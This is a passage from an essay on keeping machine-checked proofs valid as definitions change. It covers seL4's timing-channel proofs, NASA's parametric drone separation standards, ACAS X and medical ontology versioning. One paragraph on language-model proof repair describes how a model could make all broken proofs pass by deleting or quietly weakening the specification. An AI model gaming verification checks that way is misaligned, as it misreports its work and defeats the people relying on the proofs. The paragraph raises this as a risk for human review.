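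Revision also affects another of her concerns, that a regulator or another company should be able to rely on a proof it did not produce. She notes that such a party needs good reason to believe the proof is about the system in question. It would also need to know which version of the definition the proof used. If a certificate for the workshop included only the word "Harmed", and not whether the threshold was 10 or 20, a regulator could not tell what it guaranteed.

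In the 2026 thesis, Ammann explicitly asks which institutions could sustain contestability once the technology is in use. She also observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions in both. These tools would help someone prepare a challenge to a definition, but an institution would still have to hear the challenge.

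Most of this remains a plan. Ammann presents the database features as ARIA's current thinking about what the tools should do. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on its funded teams still described a single dissertation-length document defining the modelling languages as an intended output. Work on applications has produced some models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that one team, led by the chief executive and chief technology officer of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library and mathematical models of the processes they described. This is useful groundwork for a world model, but it doesn't test whether a proof still holds when the definition of harm changes.

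The turn to cybersecurity may postpone such a test. A requirement that one program not read another's memory is easier to state formally than a requirement not to harm people, and fewer members of the public will want to dispute it. Ammann's main evidence that verified components can withstand attack comes from HACMS, a US military research programme in which teams of attackers failed to defeat components such as the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system.

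## The seL4 kernel and a kind of leak its proofs did not cover

seL4, one of the components that the HACMS attackers failed to defeat, is a microkernel with an unusually complete set of machine-checked proofs. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, and it has to stop programs from reading or altering each other's data. The proofs show that seL4 does this, with an exception that the researchers stated openly: a program may still work out another program's secrets from how long things take. In January 2018, the disclosure of the Spectre attacks turned such timing leaks from a specialist worry into a pressing one. In 2026, researchers were still working to extend the proofs to cover them.

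### Three proofs and their assumptions

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported the first of the kernel's proofs, a proof of functional correctness. It shows that the kernel's C code always conforms to an abstract specification of what each operation does. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The researchers checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The work took about 20 person-years, including developing tools, and verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects.

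Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the kernel's start-up code were correct. They also assumed that the kernel properly managed the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that keep copies of recently used data. The proof covered 7,500 lines of C code, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, and left out the other 1,200 because they were start-up code.

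*seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011), proved limits on what data a program can change and how its permissions can grow. Two years later, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that information flows between separate groups of programs only where the system's policy allows it. Their theorem applies to 8,830 lines of C. The proof added 27,756 lines, and the work took about 51 person-months, including changes to the kernel and its specification.

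### A model without a clock

To prove confidentiality, Murray and colleagues compared two runs of the system that differ only in a secret held by program A. If program B observes the same things in both runs, it can't have learned the secret from A. For example, if the secret is 0 in one run and 1 in the other, and B reads a number from its own memory, that number must be the same in both runs.

| What happens when B reads | Run in which the secret is 0 | Run in which the secret is 1 |
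|---|---|---|
| The number B gets | 7 | 7 |
| The time the read takes | 10 nanoseconds | 40 nanoseconds |

The 2013 model includes the number but not how long the read takes. In the model, the two runs look identical to B, so the theorem correctly implies that nothing leaks. On a real machine, B can time the read and learn the secret. The times differ because A and B share a cache. If A uses the cache heavily, it pushes out B's data, which B then has to fetch from slower memory.

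Murray and colleagues wrote that timing channels through shared caches certainly existed in seL4, and left it to whoever deployed the kernel to reduce them, because the remedies slow the system. They also argued that nobody could completely eliminate such leaks on modern commodity hardware. In their account, attackers break systems with published security proofs when the proof is invalid, when its assumptions are unrealistic, or when the proven property is weaker than people thought. A customer who assumed that "information flow security" covered timing would have thought the property was stronger than it was.

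The Spectre attacks made the omission matter more. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in its caches. An operator might once have hoped to prevent deliberate leaks by keeping malicious programs away from secrets, but with Spectre, attackers can exploit these early guesses to make innocent code leak secrets through timing. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, conclude that nobody can realistically rule out leaking code, so the operating system has to isolate programs well enough that such code cannot send anything out.

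The 2013 confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it only covers leaks through the channels in its hardware model. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the model leaves out some channels. The theorem ruled out the same leaks before and after January 2018, but afterward those leaks made up a smaller part of what customers feared.

In effect, the definition of harm widened from "B learns the secret from stored data" to "B learns the secret from stored data or timing". The old proof still covers stored data, so researchers needed a new one only for timing. But the model had no variable for timing, just as the model in the lunch trolley example had none for the camera.

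### Time protection

Qian Ge and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Time Protection* (2018) and built it into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel gives each program its own share of the large caches outside the processor core. It can't divide the small stores inside the core this way, so it wipes them whenever it switches from A to B. Wiping takes longer if A has left more in them, and B could learn something about A from the delay. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time before starting B.

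Ge and colleagues tested the design on Arm and x86 processors. It caused little slowdown and closed most of the leaks, but these processors kept some internal records that no instruction could wipe. Other researchers then added such an instruction to an open-source processor, and Buckley and colleagues tested their own version of seL4 on it. When A and B shared one copy of the kernel's code, A could pass B a measurable signal of 9.6 thousandths of a bit. With separate copies, the signal fell to 0.1 thousandths, no more than statistical noise. *fence.t.s* (2024) describes a similar instruction for a faster and more complicated processor. The instruction closed every timing channel the researchers measured inside the core.

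Such tests can miss a leak that nobody thought to measure, which is why the seL4 researchers wanted a proof. It looked hopeless at first, because manufacturers don't specify exactly how long each instruction takes. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, argued that the exact times don't matter. They treat the time an instruction takes as

t = f(x),

where x is the state of the hardware that affects the program's speed, and f is a fixed function that nobody needs to know. If A's secret can't affect x, then x is the same in both runs, and so is t. In the table above, both reads would take 10 nanoseconds or both would take 40. The argument works for every possible f, which makes it a parametric proof. A processor with different speeds would need no new proof, provided that the kernel could still partition or reset everything that affects timing.

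Buckley and colleagues turned this idea into a formal model, which was harder than expected because the state of a cache depends on the order in which a program uses memory, and processors can change that order. They therefore record only a deliberate overestimate of the set of addresses a program might touch, and prove their result for every possible sequence of accesses within that set.

Their main theorem, checked in Isabelle, applies to a kernel that keeps secrets confidential in the old sense while also keeping the record of touched addresses. Each program's touched addresses must stay within its own share of memory, and the kernel must carry out every switch correctly. If those conditions hold, no secret reaches any modelled hardware state that another program can observe. The theorem covers a single processor core and programs that are not allowed to communicate. Buckley and colleagues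 had not yet proved that seL4 itself meets the conditions.

The formal work also exposed a mistake that nobody had noticed in tests. Ge and colleagues had tried to put the cache into a known state by loading some shared kernel data into it at every switch. Buckley and colleagues found that this guarantees a known state only if one knows how the cache chooses which data to discard, which manufacturers generally don't publish.

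### How the change spread through the proofs

By 2023, the seL4 proofs had grown to well over a million lines, so the researchers wanted to keep as many of the proofs as they could. They began by adding the set of touched addresses to the specification. Reading memory changed nothing in the old specification, but now every read may add an address to the set.

Suppose a function looks up a program's priority, which the kernel keeps at address 12. An old lemma (an intermediate theorem that other proofs use) states that the lookup leaves the system's state unchanged. That lemma is now false, because the lookup adds 12 to the set. Any proof that used the lemma fails too, even if it is about something unrelated to timing. Hundreds of seL4's lemmas depended on some operation leaving the state unchanged.

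Many of these failures can be repaired in a routine way. The researchers replace "the lookup changes nothing" with "the lookup changes nothing except the set of touched addresses". According to one old theorem, the kernel's idle thread, which runs when there is nothing else to do, is always idle. That theorem doesn't involve the set, so an operation that changes only the set can't make it false. Buckley and colleagues built tools that identify such operations and theorems and complete the proofs connecting them.

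Other repairs need new mathematics. No old lemma establishes that the touched addresses belong to the running program, because the old specification didn't record them. Researchers also have to connect the abstract specification to the C code, which they do through an intermediate version of the kernel. If T is the set of addresses predicted in the specification, T′ the set in the intermediate version and T″ the set in the C code, they need to prove

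T″ ⊆ T′ ⊆ T,

which means that the code never touches an address outside the prediction. But some of the kernel's variables get addresses only at the lower levels. If the proof turns up an address that the specification doesn't predict, somebody has to add it there and prove the information-flow theorem again.

Murray and colleagues faced a related difficulty in 2013. A specification can leave choices open, for instance by requiring only that a function return some whole number. Code that returns a secret number meets this requirement but leaks the secret, so a confidentiality proof about the specification would give little assurance about the code. Murray and colleagues solved this by removing every open choice that a program could observe, which took about 23 of their 51 person-months. The same solution is impossible for timing because manufacturers deliberately leave the order of memory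 accesses open, so Buckley and colleagues use the oversized set of addresses instead.

The repair was larger than the team could manage. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counts more than 125 places where the specification now changes the set. About 685 breakages remained after the repairs the team had already made: roughly 245 in the proofs of basic invariants, 94 in the access control proofs and 346 in the information flow proofs. Sison describes this approach as the original plan and concludes that it broke too many proofs. Nair's 2025 thesis, *Updating L4v invariants to aid time protection proofs*, discusses a modified approach. Another, Liang's *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection*, deals with the step from the intermediate version to C.

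*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) described the proofs as ongoing work in July 2026. The hardware was further ahead. A research platform now has an instruction that wipes everything inside the core and then waits until a fixed time. Ge had found that mainstream processors lacked such an instruction. The platform can also wipe selected parts of the large caches, a requirement that emerged from the later work on the proofs.

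Klein and colleagues' records from the first proof show how widely the cost of such repairs can vary.

| Change to the kernel | Work needed to repair the proof |
|---|---|
| A local optimisation with no visible effect | Little, roughly in proportion to the size of the change |
| A new operation that combines several existing ones | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
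| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | About one person-year |

The single-use permissions affected less than 5 per cent of the code but required work equal to 17 per cent of the original proof effort, because they broke assumptions that many other proofs relied on. The set of touched addresses is a more extreme case, because although it is a single new item, it changes what it means to read memory.

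Part of the effort comes from how the seL4 researchers wrote their proofs, long before anyone planned to prove anything about timing. *Granite* (2026) suggests that a team starting afresh could reuse more. Its method covers timing from individual circuits up to the instructions that software uses, and it reuses existing techniques for proving functional correctness "largely intact". This requires a specification that determines which of the permitted behaviours occurs. Researchers who have a processor's full design can write one, but the seL4 team wants results that apply to processors whose designs it can't see.

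### Translating old proofs automatically

Ringer and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, automated one kind of repair. Their tool works in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle, and applies when the old and new definitions are equivalent. This means that there is a translation f from old to new and a translation g from new to old, and that neither loses anything:

g(f(a)) = a and f(g(b)) = b,

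for every old item a and every new item b. One of their examples replaces numbers written as a row of strokes with binary numbers. Five strokes become 101, and 101 becomes five strokes again. The tool uses the two translations to turn a proof about strokes into a proof about binary numbers, and then suggests a version that a person can read and maintain.

The change to seL4 isn't of this kind, because the new definition carries information that the old one lacks. Two states of the new model can have identical memory contents even though the program has touched only address 1 in one and addresses 1 and 2 in the other. The old model doesn't record touched addresses, so g translates both states into the same old state, and no f can recover which of the two it came from.

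Researchers could restore the equivalence by pairing each old state with a set of addresses. The tool could then translate between these pairs and the new states, which would preserve the theorem about stored data. But the old proofs don't cover how the set changes, so to prove a theorem about timing, somebody would still have to work out how every operation affects the set.

### Repair by language models

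Language models could do some of the work that remains after translation. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *APOLLO*, tested a system that sends a model's proof to the proof assistant Lean, isolates the parts that fail and has the model retry them. On miniF2F, a collection of mathematics problems at the level of school competitions, the system raised the success rates of two general-purpose models, o3-mini and o4-mini, from 3–7 per cent to over 40 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

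The result shows that a model can make good use of error messages from a proof assistant, but the task was easier than repairing seL4 in one important way, because each problem came with a fixed statement to prove. In seL4, many of the old lemmas are now false, so they can't be proved. A model would have to replace each false lemma with a true statement that is still strong enough for all the proofs that use it.

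If the model may change statements, somebody has to check which ones it changed. The quickest way to repair all 685 breakages would be to delete the set of touched addresses from the specification. Isabelle would then accept every old proof again, but the kernel would have no proof of time protection. A subtler edit, such as leaving one cache out of the list of things B can observe, would be harder to spot among hundreds of legitimate repairs. ARIA's planned incremental checking would also leave it to people to spot such edits.

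### Deciding which leaks count

Even with a perfect repair tool, researchers would still have to choose what the theorem should cover. Programs can also leak secrets through a machine's power consumption, temperature or sound. Buckley and colleagues exclude these leaks because an attacker generally has to be near the machine. That is reasonable for a server in a locked building but less so for a phone or a bank card. They also exclude leaks between processor cores that compete for the same connection to memory. Heiser and colleagues exclude these too, on the practical grounds that no mainstream hardware can prevent them.

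Researchers' beliefs about what they can prove have influenced the definition before. In 2013, Murray and colleagues thought the best anyone could do about timing leaks was to slow them. Six years later, Heiser, Klein and Murray wanted to rule them out as completely as leaks through storage. By then, Ge and colleagues had built a working design, and Heiser and colleagues were asking manufacturers for hardware to support it.

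Some choices also make the kernel slower. Suppose the policy allows A to send messages to B but allows no information to flow back. When A sends a message, the kernel writes to B's memory, and the time this takes depends on what B has been doing, so information about B reaches A. Buckley and colleagues expect that preventing this will require a separate way of sending messages, so that the existing one stays fast. The designers of each system would then choose between the two, and a patient whose medical records were in B would have reason to ask which they chose.

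## How aviation turned "well clear" into a formula that can be adjusted

The seL4 researchers tried to add timing to proofs written without timing in mind. NASA researchers working on unmanned aircraft were better prepared, because they expected the central definition in their proofs to change. US flight rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, but in 2014 the experts had not agreed what that meant in feet and seconds. The researchers therefore treated the distances and times as parameters and proved what they could for all values at once.

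### Why drones needed a number

Under the US right-of-way rule, a pilot who must give way to another aircraft "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, current to July 2026, still doesn't define "well clear". Pilots look out of the window and decide how much room to leave. Rorie, Monk and colleagues describe this as a subjective judgement in *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations in the Terminal*. Like "reasonable care" in negligence law, the phrase leaves hard cases open until they arise.

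An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board to watch for other aircraft. In 2009, a workshop sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded that unmanned aircraft must be able to remain well clear of other traffic as well as avoid collisions. Software can't warn a remote pilot about losing well clear unless somebody has defined the boundary.

A research panel of government and outside experts considered several definitions of "well clear". According to Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, the panel at first relied on experiments, pilots' experience and other subjective measures. The boundary had to be large enough not to worry air traffic controllers and other pilots, but small enough not to disrupt traffic. It also had to work with TCAS II, the device on airliners that orders pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. These orders can cause drastic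 manoeuvres, so a drone should move away before it triggers one.

The panel sent its recommendation to the FAA and to RTCA, a non-profit that writes technical standards for US aviation. Both commented, and then they reached a consensus. Inside GNSS reported that RTCA's committee had agreed on 35 seconds and a horizontal distance of 4,000 feet. RTCA published its standard for detect-and-avoid systems, DO-365, in May 2017.

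RTCA acknowledged concerns about how usable the definition was and whether the system would be as safe as a pilot watching for other aircraft. Others objected that the committee had written the standard without a formal safety analysis to guide it. The FAA set up its own risk panel to work out when the equipment would be good enough.

### The formula

Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, give the definition with the standard's values. Two aircraft have lost well clear when

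(r ≤ 4,000 ft, or both d ≤ 4,000 ft and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 35 s) and h ≤ 450 ft.

Here r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft now, and d is what that distance will be at their closest approach if neither turns or changes speed. The difference in height is h. The symbol τ stands for "modified tau", an estimate of the time until closest approach that TCAS II also uses:

τ = (r² − 4,000²) / (r × c),

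where c is the speed at which r is shrinking. If r isn't shrinking, the software sets τ to −1 and the time condition fails. The full definition also has a threshold for the time until the aircraft reach the same height, but DO-365 sets it to zero, which switches that condition off.

Suppose a drone and a light aeroplane are flying level, 200 feet apart in height, and one will pass directly over the other. Then d is zero, and the outcome depends on r and c.

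| Encounter | r | c | τ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 16,000 ft | 500 ft/s | 30 s | Violation |
| Head-on, further away | 20,000 ft | 500 ft/s | 38.4 s | Well clear |
| Slow overtaking | 5,000 ft | 10 ft/s | 180 s | Well clear |

In the first encounter, τ is (256 million − 16 million) divided by 8 million, or 30 seconds, so the aircraft have lost well clear even though they are about three miles apart. The second pair will stay well clear for about three more seconds. The third pair are much closer but have plenty of time to act. If the first pair had been 500 feet apart in height, they would have been well clear too.

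### Properties that hold for every threshold

The experts could disagree about 4,000 feet and still agree on how any sensible definition should behave. In *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models for the Integration of UAS* (2014), Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues replaced the numbers in the formula with adjustable thresholds and left open how to estimate the time to closest approach. They then proved properties of the resulting family in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a theorem prover used here as Isabelle is used for seL4. Dutle lists two further properties, convergence and nesting (which he calls "extensibility").

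| Property | Meaning | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | The formula gives the same result for both aircraft | One pilot gets an alert and the other doesn't |
| Local convexity | On straight courses, there is at most one unbroken period of violation | An alert stops and then starts again |
| Convergence | On straight courses, any such period includes the closest approach | An alert stops while the aircraft are still getting closer |
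| Nesting | Smaller thresholds give a region inside the larger one | A severe alert comes before a mild one |
| Inclusion | With suitable thresholds, the region encloses the one in which TCAS II issues orders | The airliner's TCAS reacts before the drone does |

Symmetry shows why one proof can cover so many definitions. The formula takes the drone's position and velocity relative to the aeroplane, which we can write as the vectors s and v. Looked at from the aeroplane, these become −s and −v. The horizontal condition depends only on s², v² and the product s·v, and

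(−s)·(−v) = s·v,

so nothing changes. The vertical condition is unaffected for the same reason. No threshold appears in the argument, so it works for 4,000 feet, 2,000 feet or any other positive distance.

Local convexity depends on how the designers estimate time. An older version of TCAS used plain tau, the range divided by the closing speed. As two aircraft approach their closest point, the closing speed falls towards zero and plain tau rises sharply, even though the aircraft are near each other. Muñoz and colleagues give an example in which the aircraft lose well clear after 91 seconds, regain it seven seconds later and lose it again seven seconds after that. They proved that this pattern can't occur with modified tau or two other estimates, whatever the thresholds.

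The choice of estimate also affects the size of the region. For one encounter with the same thresholds, the area in which a violation would occur ranged from 5.7 square nautical miles with plain tau to 6.7 with the most cautious estimate. Modified tau gave 6.1. Muñoz and colleagues proved that the estimates always come in the same order, so a designer who switches from modified tau to the most cautious estimate knows that every old violation will still be a violation.

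The panel treated symmetry, local convexity and inclusion as necessary conditions for any definition. Muñoz (2015), in *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems*, reports that these conditions helped the panel discard two of the three proposed definitions. The proofs narrowed the choice before anyone had settled the numbers. They could not establish that a particular distance was safe, because a region too small to be useful can also be symmetric and locally convex.

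### DAIDALUS

NASA built these definitions into DAIDALUS, free software that warns a remote pilot of conflicts and shows which turns, speeds and altitudes would avoid them. RTCA's standard includes it as the reference implementation, which manufacturers can compare their own systems against. Dutle says equipment in service also uses it, including the US Navy's Guardian system.

The central theorem concerns a function that predicts when two aircraft will lose well clear. Given their positions, velocities and a period to look ahead, it returns a start time and an end time. Muñoz and colleagues proved that, for every time t in the period,

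the aircraft are in violation at t if and only if start ≤ t ≤ end.

Whatever the thresholds, the function therefore neither misses a violation nor reports a false one. The theorem assumes that the position and velocity data are accurate and that both aircraft keep flying straight at constant speed. Further theorems cover the advice DAIDALUS gives. For example, if it marks a manoeuvre as free of conflict, the drone will meet none along that path within the period.

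This is the kind of parametric proof that Dalrymple's general form for certificates would allow, but it concerns a definition that regulators and manufacturers use. According to NASA's documentation, the thresholds are settings in a configuration file, so a user can change them without rewriting the algorithm or repeating the proof. DAIDALUS itself relies on this for its earlier, milder alerts, which use the same formula with larger thresholds. Nesting ensures that the alerts become more severe in the right order.

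### Revisions that fit the formula

Experts soon wanted different numbers for different aircraft. AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reported that in 2017 the research panel settled on a working definition for small drones near manned aircraft of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. This definition has no time condition. Muñoz and colleagues had allowed for this, since setting both time thresholds to zero turns the region into a cylinder.

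In the head-on encounter, the aircraft are 16,000 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet apart in height, and they close at 500 feet per second. Under DO-365's values, they are already in violation and remain so for 40 seconds, until they have passed and are 4,000 feet apart horizontally. Under the small-drone values, the violation starts after 28 seconds, when r falls to 2,000 feet, and ends after 36 seconds. The same theorem guarantees the predictions under both sets of values.

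Nesting also lets some evidence about flights carry over. Moving from DO-365's values to the small-drone values narrows the definition of losing well clear, so a proved limit on how often a drone does so still holds if the drone flies exactly as before. Moving the other way would require a new proof.

According to RTCA, a later edition, DO-365B, extended the standard to take-offs and landings near airports. It also included a definition of "well clear" for "non-cooperative" aircraft, which don't broadcast their position by transponder. Researchers had simulated many encounters to compare four candidate definitions. All four were similarly safe, but one without a time condition had a better pattern of alerts. Proofs in PVS could not have settled the choice, because the theorems apply equally to all four.

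AOPA also noted that the small-drone distances needed more study before they could go into a regulation. Because the proof is parametric, engineers don't have to re-prove the software when the distances change, but someone still has to produce evidence that the new distances are safe.

The software also had to change. The first version of DAIDALUS used one definition for all traffic, while the second can apply different thresholds to each aircraft the drone meets, or switch thresholds when the drone enters the airspace around an airport. Narkawicz and colleagues found that this complicated the advice to pilots. In the first version, a numbered alert level triggered guidance on how to regain well clear. Once each aircraft had its own set of levels, the same number could mean different things, so the researchers had to introduce a common label. The theorems about pairs of aircraft did not cover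 how to combine several definitions into one piece of advice.

Using several definitions at once also makes the symmetry theorem easier to misread. It holds for every threshold, but only if both aircraft use the same one. Suppose a drone's software has switched to 2,000 feet and the other aircraft's software still uses 4,000. If the two are at the same height, 3,000 feet from each other and moving apart, the other aircraft's software reports a violation and the drone's doesn't, even though both programs are working correctly. To keep the benefit of the proof, the operators would have to adopt the revision together or have the software agree on a version during each encounter.

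RTCA has continued to revise the standard. By September 2022 the standard was in its fourth edition, the 840-page DO-365C, according to the listing for RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022). Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA updates UAS DAA safety standards* reported further changes to that edition, and RTCA approved new terms of reference for the committee in March (RTCA, 2026).

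### When the data are uncertain

The original theorems assumed accurate data, but radar and radio reports contain errors. Adjusting the distance and time thresholds could not remove that assumption, so Narkawicz and colleagues had to write new algorithms and prove new theorems about them.

One of their methods adds up the largest errors the sensors might plausibly make. If each aircraft's reported position could be wrong by 100 feet, the distance between them could be wrong by 200. A reported distance of 4,150 feet might really be 3,950, so the software reports a possible violation. The revised theorem guarantees that the software will report every real violation as long as the errors stay within their limits and the aircraft fly straight. Unlike the original "if and only if" theorem, it doesn't guarantee that every reported violation is real, since the true distance might be 4,150 feet after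 all.

Their other method uses a probability rule that holds whatever the distribution of the errors. Under this rule, the probability that a quantity is at least √(1/p − 1) standard deviations from its average is no more than 2p. For p = 0.1, errors of three standard deviations or more occur at most 20 per cent of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve, the true figure would be about 0.3 per cent. With this rule, engineers don't have to assume a bell curve, but the software will give more unnecessary alerts.

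These proofs also cover less of the finished product than seL4's do. They apply to algorithms written in PVS, which the researchers translated by hand into Java and C++. To catch translation mistakes, NASA runs both versions on the same test cases and compares the results. Narkawicz and colleagues had not yet done this for the new algorithms when they described them. A revision can therefore introduce a fault into the code even if the theorem still holds.

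### Concerns that the formula can't express

Suppose regulators decided that "well clear" should also protect drones from wake turbulence, the spinning air that a large aircraft leaves behind. A jet flying at 400 feet per second crosses a small drone's route, and the drone reaches the same spot a minute later. By then the jet is about 24,000 feet away and still moving away. Under the formula, the drone is well clear, although the air around it may be violent enough to flip it over.

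Raising the horizontal threshold to 24,000 feet would catch this case, but it would also flag a drone that far ahead of the jet or to either side, where there is no wake. The danger from wake depends on the jet's weight, the wind and where the jet was a minute ago, and the formula has no variables for these. According to NASA's documentation, DAIDALUS doesn't keep earlier positions either. Engineers would have to extend the model before they could state the new definition.

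Some of the proved properties would also become doubtful. The jet's wake endangers the drone, but the drone's wake hardly affects the jet, so an accurate definition wouldn't be symmetric. Muñoz and colleagues point out that designers can make any time estimate symmetric by calculating it from each aircraft's position and using the smaller or larger result. Here, that could alert the jet's pilot to a danger that only the drone faces. Local convexity could fail too, because a drone flying straight might cross a turning jet's wake twice.

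Noise has even less to do with the formula. Two aircraft can be well clear of each other while both fly low over a school and disturb people on the ground. A definition that covered noise would need to include those people and how loud each aircraft sounds to them. Its thresholds would probably depend on the time of day, and residents might reasonably want a say in setting them.

Standards usually leave out extra hazards. The 2023 edition of ASTM's specification for small drones covers only the avoidance of crewed aircraft. It leaves other drones and terrain for future work and sets no requirements for avoiding birds or bad weather. This keeps the definition manageable, but a drone that meets the specification could still fly into a hillside.

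### ACAS X and its decision tables

The verification of ACAS X, which the FAA developed to succeed TCAS II, dealt instead with changes to the system's advice under a fixed definition of a near-collision. ACAS X looks up its advice in very large tables, which engineers compute in advance by optimising a model of how encounters unfold. Engineers can revise these tables, for example to reduce unnecessary alerts.

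In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a given piece of advice to a pilot is safe. Suppose another aircraft is flying level and will be at its closest in 20 seconds, and the advice is to climb at 25 feet per second. The pilot's aircraft will gain 500 feet in that time. If it started 300 feet below the other aircraft, it ends up 200 feet above, which is safe. If it started 450 feet below, it ends up only 50 feet above, which is dangerously close.

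Jeannin and colleagues proved general conditions of this kind with the theorem prover KeYmaera, which can prove properties of continuous motion. They assumed, among other things, that the pilot follows the advice within set limits and that the other aircraft doesn't manoeuvre. They then compared the conditions with the real tables and found cases where the tables gave advice that the theorem did not support.

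Such a counterexample did not always mean that the aircraft would collide, because ACAS X can change its advice as an encounter develops. A climb that looks unsafe when held throughout the encounter may be acceptable if ACAS X still has time to advise a steeper one. In 2017, Jeannin and colleagues extended the proof to take later advice into account.

The theorem describes the motion of the aircraft, not the tables, so it remains valid when engineers revise them. The comparison has to be repeated after each revision, because an entry that was safe in one version may be unsafe in the next. Jeannin and colleagues repeated it on a newer version of the tables in a second paper in 2015. The comparison would also need repeating if regulators enlarged the distance that counts as a near-collision, even if the tables hadn't changed. Advice that clears the other aircraft by 110 feet passes when the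 required distance is 100 feet but fails when it is 150.

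## Versioning in medical and biological vocabularies

The aviation researchers expected revisions to change the numbers in a formula, but editors of medical and biological vocabularies add, redefine and withdraw whole categories, sometimes every month. Hospitals and laboratories meanwhile go on using records that contain the old categories. The editors have dependable methods for keeping those records readable, but it is harder to tell whether a conclusion drawn under an old version still holds.

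### How SNOMED CT retires a concept

SNOMED CT is an ontology that hospitals use to record diagnoses, procedures and drugs. Lutz and Wolter (2009), in *Deciding Inseparability and Conservative Extensions in the Description Logic EL*, put its size at almost half a million vocabulary items. SNOMED International, which maintains it, currently publishes a new international edition every month.

Every concept has a permanent number, and editors never alter or delete a row of the published files. To change a concept, they add a row with the same number and a new date. To retire it, they add a row that marks it as inactive. SNOMED International's *History Mechanism* gives the history of concept 101291009 as an example:

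| Release | Active? | Module | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2007 | Yes | 1 | Primitive |
| 1 January 2008 | Yes | 2 | Primitive |
| 1 July 2008 | Yes | 2 | Defined |
| 1 January 2009 | No | 2 | Primitive |

For a "primitive" concept, the ontology lists conditions that every case must meet. For a "defined" one, meeting those conditions is also enough to qualify. The last change of status has no effect, since software ignores that column once a concept is inactive. A doctor reading a note from August 2008 can use the third row to see how the ontology described the concept then. The history has gaps, because only the final state gets a row when editors change a concept several times between two releases.

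Editors also have to give a reason for retiring a concept. The reason determines how they link it to active concepts, according to SNOMED International's *Changes to Components*. These are some of the combinations:

| Reason for retirement | Link | Number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Same as | Exactly one |
| Erroneous | Replaced by | Exactly one |
| Ambiguous | Possibly equivalent to | One or more |
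| Outdated | Replaced by, or possibly replaced by | Any number, including none |
| Meaning unknown | None | None |

*Management of Inactivated International Concepts within an Extension*, from SNOMED International, explains that someone searching old records can include retired concepts by following the links between them and their replacements. This works well for duplicates, because the retired concept and its replacement mean the same thing. It works less well for ambiguous concepts. Suppose a hospital has 100 records under an ambiguous concept, which editors then replace with two clearer ones, A and B. The doctor meant A in 60 of the records and B in the other 40. A search for A that ignores the links returns none of these records, while one that follows them returns all 100, with no way to tell from the codes alone which 60 are right.

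Editors may improve a concept's logical definition without giving the concept a new number. According to SNOMED International's *Versioning*, the concept's full name establishes its meaning, and the logical definition helps computers process that meaning. If correcting an error in the name could change the meaning, the editors retire the concept and create another. If the error is only a misspelling, such as "Assthma", they correct it.

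A SNOMED CT concept can keep its number and intended meaning while its logical definition changes. This suits a doctor, who reads the name, but software draws its conclusions from the logical definition, so a conclusion that followed in one release may not follow in the next. SNOMED International publishes every past definition, so people can reconstruct the old conclusion if they know which release it came from.

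Adding a concept can also require editors to revise existing ones. When they create "surgical replacement" as a more specific kind of "replacement", they have to review the surgical procedures already defined with the general term and change those definitions.

### Compatibility labels in OWL 2

OWL 2, the World Wide Web Consortium's language for writing ontologies, has standard labels for some of this information. Developers can give each version its own identifier and use `owl:priorVersion` to point to an earlier one. They can use `owl:backwardCompatibleWith` to say that the new version is compatible with an earlier one, or `owl:incompatibleWith` to say that it isn't. They can also mark a term as deprecated to advise people to stop using it.

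These labels are annotations, and reasoning software draws no conclusions from them under OWL 2's direct semantics. A developer could reverse the definition of "harm", label the result backward compatible, and get no error message. The labels record what the developer believes about the new version, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

### Testing whether an addition is conservative

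Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, proposed that software should check additions to an ontology. Let T be the old ontology and T′ the old ontology plus the additions. T′ is a conservative extension of T if, for all descriptions C and D in T's vocabulary,

whenever T′ implies "every C is a D", T already implies it.

The additions may have any number of consequences for the new terms, but they must not produce a new conclusion that uses only the old terms.

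An addition can fail this test in a way that is easy to miss. In an example from Lutz and Wolter, an ontology covers mothers, fathers, males, females and humans. A designer adds the term "parent" with two rules: anything that has a human child is a parent, and every parent is human. Together, the rules imply that anything with a human child is human, a statement that uses only old terms and did not follow before. The old categories keep their places in the hierarchy, so a designer who compared the hierarchies before and after the addition would miss the change.

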